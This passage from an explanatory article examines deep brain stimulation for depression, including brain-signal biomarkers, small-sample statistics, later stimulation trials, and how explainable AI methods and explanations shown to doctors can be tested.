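Under the third arrangement, a device that adjusted the voltage to produce the best possible signal could leave the patient just as depressed. The result is also hard to interpret because psychiatrists chose when to raise the dose, partly on the basis of recent symptoms, and a bad week often gives way to a better one without treatment. Alagapan and colleagues compared the changes with those after randomly chosen weeks without an increase and found a significant difference, but the random weeks were not necessarily bad ones.

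The small sample also limits the statistics. Several of the main comparisons have a p-value of 0.031. If a rhythm were equally likely to rise or fall in each patient, the probability that it would rise in all five is

(1/2)⁵ = 0.031

This is the lowest p-value the test can give for five people. A two-sided test, which also allows for the rhythm falling in all five, would give 0.062, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The researchers give this as their reason for using one-sided tests.

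One of these comparisons concerns the left low beta rhythm, which in all five patients was weaker in the first month of stimulation than before stimulation began, and stronger in the last month. Earlier studies of brief stimulation during surgery had found only the decrease. Adjusting the treatment to reproduce that short-term effect would therefore push the rhythm in the wrong direction for long-term recovery. Fellous and colleagues had warned that stimulation has mixed short-term and long-term effects, and that relying on a single outcome measure can lead to wrong conclusions.

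Alagapan and colleagues suggest that this reversal occurs because beta activity may help maintain whatever state the brain is in. Its early decrease would then release the patient from the depressed state, and its later increase would stabilise the healthy one. They proposed this after seeing the reversal, so the same recordings cannot test it.

Two other kinds of data make it less likely that the signal merely reflects the quirks of the Hamilton scale. The researchers trained a separate classifier for each patient on facial movements in videos of the weekly interviews. Patients who recovered early according to the brain signal also tended to recover early according to the face classifiers. Scans from before surgery showed that patients with more damage in the connections around the target took longer to recover. But these comparisons also use data from just five people, and the researchers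 did not correct the scan results for the number of tests.

### Later studies of stimulation

The depression signal needs to work in patients outside the original study. When the study came out, NIH reported that the team was testing the findings in a second group at Mount Sinai in New York. Other research teams have since looked for signals in different parts of the brain.

*Prefrontal–bed nucleus of the stria terminalis physiological and neuropsychological biomarkers* reports a randomised trial with 26 patients. The electrodes targeted the nucleus accumbens and the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis, which is closely connected to the amygdala. In the open-label phase, when everyone knew they were receiving stimulation, half the patients responded and 35 per cent reached remission. Patients with a weaker theta rhythm in the bed nucleus, and weaker coupling between this region and the prefrontal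 cortex, did better after 3, 6 and 12 months.

The researchers measured theta before long-term treatment began, so theta might help doctors choose whom to operate on. This is a different use from following a patient's recovery, and the two studies' signals differ in region and frequency. According to *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank*, theta also tracked passing anxiety, and long-term stimulation lowered theta further. Patients may improve because stimulation lowers theta, but low theta before treatment could also be a sign of less anxiety or of a more treatable form of depression.

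*Deep Brain Stimulation Induces Antidepressant Effects by Restoring High‐Fidelity Communication* followed five patients for two years, all with electrodes in the same two brain regions, and found that six electrical measures together were closely related to symptoms. The schedule allowed for 11 follow-up visits per patient, or 55 in total, but visits by the same person are not independent. With six measures and only five people, the close fit could partly reflect differences between patients that have nothing to do with treatment.

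Comparing active with sham stimulation in the same people gives better evidence of cause. *Deep brain stimulation modulates directional limbic connectivity in major depressive disorder* made this comparison in nine patients with electrodes in another location, the internal capsule. The researchers scanned the patients before surgery and after a year of treatment. They then scanned each patient twice within two weeks under double-blind conditions, once with active and once with sham stimulation. They also scanned twelve healthy people at the same intervals to show how much the measurements change without treatment.

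Ordinary correlations between brain regions did not differ between active and sham stimulation. Dynamic causal models, which estimate the direction of influence, showed differences, mainly in connections of the insula. Over the first year, the changes had centred on the amygdala. The insula result is better evidence that stimulation had an effect, because stimulation was the planned difference between the two scans. The amygdala changes could be a slow effect of stimulation, a result of feeling better, or both. Two weeks is probably too short to tell which, since an effect that builds up over months may not disappear as soon as the current stops.

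A closed-loop device records brain activity and uses it to control stimulation. *Intracranial closed-loop neuromodulation as an intervention for neuropsychiatric disorders* describes 2021 work by Scangos and colleagues that used gamma activity in the amygdala to recognise severe symptoms. In the first recordings, models based on this signal were right 77 per cent of the time. Once the permanent device was in place, its detections accounted for 59 per cent of the variance in depression ratings. According to the overview, the clinicians were not always blinded. Expectations could therefore have influenced the symptom ratings that the researchers used to validate the signal.

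Evidence about where to stimulate is also still largely correlational. UA.News' *DBS improvement linked to three brain pathways* summarises a study of several patient groups with electrodes in the subcallosal cingulate. Lasting improvement was associated with stimulation of three bundles of nerve fibres. At different centres, the stimulation had not engaged one of these, the left cingulum bundle, in patients who did not respond. The researchers did not test whether moving the electrodes or redirecting the current to reach this bundle helps. UTHealth Houston's *Revisiting Deep Brain Stimulation for Depression* (2025) presents a pooled analysis of 172 patients with implants in this region and describes further randomised trials as essential before widespread use.

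### Testing an explanation against its rivals

The explainer in the depression study described a classifier, but the researchers wanted to learn about depression. *Put it to the Test* (Boge and Mosig, 2025) argues that the output of an explanation method can contribute to scientific understanding of the phenomenon being modeled, but only within research that tests the resulting explanation as strictly as any other scientific claim.

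They distinguish a narrow aim of explainable AI, explaining how a model works, from a broader one that also includes finding which patterns in the data the model relies on. These patterns may point to a cause in the world. For example, particle physicists removed the information about certain physical quantities from a network's data, and its performance collapsed. This showed that the network had been using the information, though not how it stored or processed it.

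On this view, a scientist can learn about the world from a network without understanding how it works inside. In the process Boge and Mosig describe, an explanation method first produces something readable, such as a map of important regions or a list of features. Researchers combine this with what they know about the subject to form a hypothesis, then derive a prediction about an experiment that was not used to train the network. The result should favour the hypothesis over its rivals.

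To make the last condition precise, they adopt a measure of how well a hypothesis H explains a piece of evidence E:

explanatory power = (P(H if E) − P(H if not E)) / (P(H if E) + P(H if not E))

P(H if E) is the probability of the hypothesis if the evidence appears, and P(H if not E) is its probability if the evidence does not appear. The measure runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means the evidence is irrelevant to the hypothesis.

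Suppose two hypotheses about the beta rhythm are equally probable: it helps to keep patients well, or it is a by-product of recovery. Under both, the probability that beta will be stronger in patients who have recovered is 0.9. Each hypothesis therefore keeps its probability of 0.5 whether or not beta is stronger, so the explanatory power of the first is (0.5 − 0.5) / (0.5 + 0.5) = 0. Now suppose an experimenter could weaken beta without changing anything else. The probability that patients would get worse is 0.9 under the first hypothesis and 0.1 under the second. The probability of the first hypothesis would rise to 0.9 if they got worse and fall to 0.1 if they did not, so its explanatory power for patients getting worse is (0.9 − 0.1) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.8. This experiment would help to choose between the hypotheses, whereas a more accurate classifier would not.

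Boge and Mosig apply their standard to three studies from the life sciences. In one, Schuhmacher and colleagues trained a network to recognise images of tissue that contained a tumour, and produced maps of the regions that influenced its output. The maps might have marked cancerous cells or merely bright pixels. The researchers stained the tissue to make the tumour visible, and the result was consistent with the maps. This was a real test with new evidence, but it confirmed only an explanation of the network's output and revealed nothing new about cancer.

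In another study, a network identified tumours with a particular defect in DNA repair. Its maps highlighted mucus-rich regions, which pathologists already associated with the defect. Boge and Mosig point out that the interpretation of these maps relied almost entirely on existing knowledge. The researchers needed the known mechanism to make sense of the maps, so the maps could not independently test it.

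They consider a study of drug-like molecules the most successful. Feldmann and colleagues trained random forests to recognise compounds that act on two particular proteins instead of one. They used Shapley values, the scores behind SHAP, to find the atoms that contributed most to the predictions. In several compounds, these atoms formed a caffeine structure. This suggested that caffeine is responsible for the double action in some types of compound, a claim about chemistry rather than about the model. The researchers then found earlier laboratory work on a different set of caffeine-based compounds that also acted on two proteins.

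This supports the hypothesis, but a search for earlier studies is a weaker test than a new experiment, because researchers may look harder for agreement than for contradiction. Boge and Mosig suggest a stronger test, in which chemists would compare varied compounds that contain caffeine with compounds that do not, or alter the caffeine part of a molecule and see whether the double action disappears. Generative causal testing already includes this kind of experiment, using new stories to check the labels of brain regions.

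The depression study partly meets this standard. Its signal is readable, and the researchers connected it with existing knowledge about beta rhythms and checked it against a relapse and facial movements not used in training. These checks support the claim that the signal tracks depression, but they do not help decide between the theory that beta maintains a healthy state and the possibility that it is a by-product.

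### Using a signal without an explanation

Fellous and colleagues take a more permissive view, writing that explanations in medicine can be beneficial but are not mandatory, and that a prediction nobody can explain may still be valuable as a biomarker. Their example is detecting amyloid plaques, the protein deposits of Alzheimer's disease, in brain images. If software finds the plaques reliably, a doctor can use the result without knowing how it recognised them.

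Control does not always require an explanation either. Designing the images that drove V4 neurons in the study by Cowley and colleagues requires only a model's predictions, so the method could also work with a model that nobody can interpret. Outside neuroscience, Boge and Mosig discuss AlphaFold2, a network that predicts protein structure, as a model that solved a decades-old prediction problem without providing a mechanism for how proteins fold.

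The history of scurvy shows both the value and the weakness of a remedy without an explanation. In the eighteenth century, the naval surgeon James Lind demonstrated that lemons cured the disease, and the British navy introduced a daily ration. But the remedy kept failing for more than a century. Some suppliers boiled the juice or stored it in copper, and the navy replaced Mediterranean lemons with West Indian limes. Nobody could say which of these changes mattered until chemists identified vitamin C in the 1930s. Their discovery also made it possible to produce the vitamin cheaply.

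The depression signal could fail in a similar way. Alagapan and colleagues measured it with stimulation briefly switched off, because the pulses distort the recording. The relation between the signal and the illness might be different with a new device that records during stimulation, or in a patient whose electrodes are in a slightly different place. Regular checks against symptoms could detect such a failure, but an explanation could help researchers predict it.

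Fellous and colleagues think some purposes require more than prediction. They expect experiments that change brain activity to offer the best hope of getting beyond correlations. They also caution that even detailed knowledge of how neurons influence one another does not amount to knowing how they cause behaviour. Their position is therefore compatible with Boge and Mosig's. A doctor who uses the depression signal as a warning needs it to be reliable, while an engineer who wants to treat depression by changing the signal also needs evidence that this will change the patient's mood.

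### Giving the explanation to a doctor

A reliable signal helps patients only if it leads to better decisions. In the depression study, psychiatrists set the voltage using symptom scores and their own judgement, and the researchers analysed the brain signal afterwards. The signal might have warned of the relapse five weeks earlier, but the study doesn't show what a psychiatrist would have done with that warning.

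Another patient shows how an explanation might help. The signal indicated a stable recovery well before the Hamilton score did. The separate items of the scale showed that anxiety had increased while the core symptoms of depression had not changed, and the psychiatrist's notes confirmed this. Without this explanation, a doctor might have relied on the total score and raised the voltage unnecessarily, or relied on the signal and overlooked the anxiety. However, the researchers looked for the explanation after noticing the mismatch, and a doctor would have to recognise it at the time.

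Fellous and colleagues argue that users should be able to judge when a result is likely to be wrong without knowing how the algorithm works. An explanation can make this easier or harder. Suppose a system gives correct yes-or-no advice in 80 of 100 cases, and doctors who don't follow the advice decide for themselves and are right 70 per cent of the time. The table compares two invented explanations with giving no explanation.

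| | Follow correct advice | Follow wrong advice | Right when advice is wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 80% | 80% | 14% | 78% |
| Persuasive explanation | 95% | 95% | 3.5% | 79.5% |
| Explanation that exposes errors | 90% | 30% | 49% | 87.4% |

The persuasive explanation slightly improves the overall result because the advice is usually correct, but it leaves doctors with almost no protection against the system's mistakes. If the system were right in only half of the cases at another hospital, doctors would be right 51 per cent of the time with the persuasive explanation and 54 per cent of the time without any explanation. Anyone who judged by the average from the first hospital alone would therefore choose the wrong design.

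A test with users therefore has to include cases where the system is wrong, and report them separately. The wolves and huskies experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues used a deliberately faulty classifier, and most of the students who had trusted it no longer did after seeing the explanations. But those students had trained in machine learning, whereas a doctor may have only a few minutes and a patient waiting.

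For the depression signal, researchers could randomly assign psychiatrists to see the symptom scores alone, the scores with the signal, or both plus an explanation of which rhythms had changed. They could compare how quickly the psychiatrists respond to real relapses, how often they raise the voltage unnecessarily, and how patients fare. Comparing the last two groups would show what the explanation adds to the signal. Such a trial would need many more patients than the six with usable recordings. *Bridging electrophysiological markers from preclinical to clinical neuropsychiatric research* also calls for replication and independent validation before anyone uses a marker to guide individual treatment.
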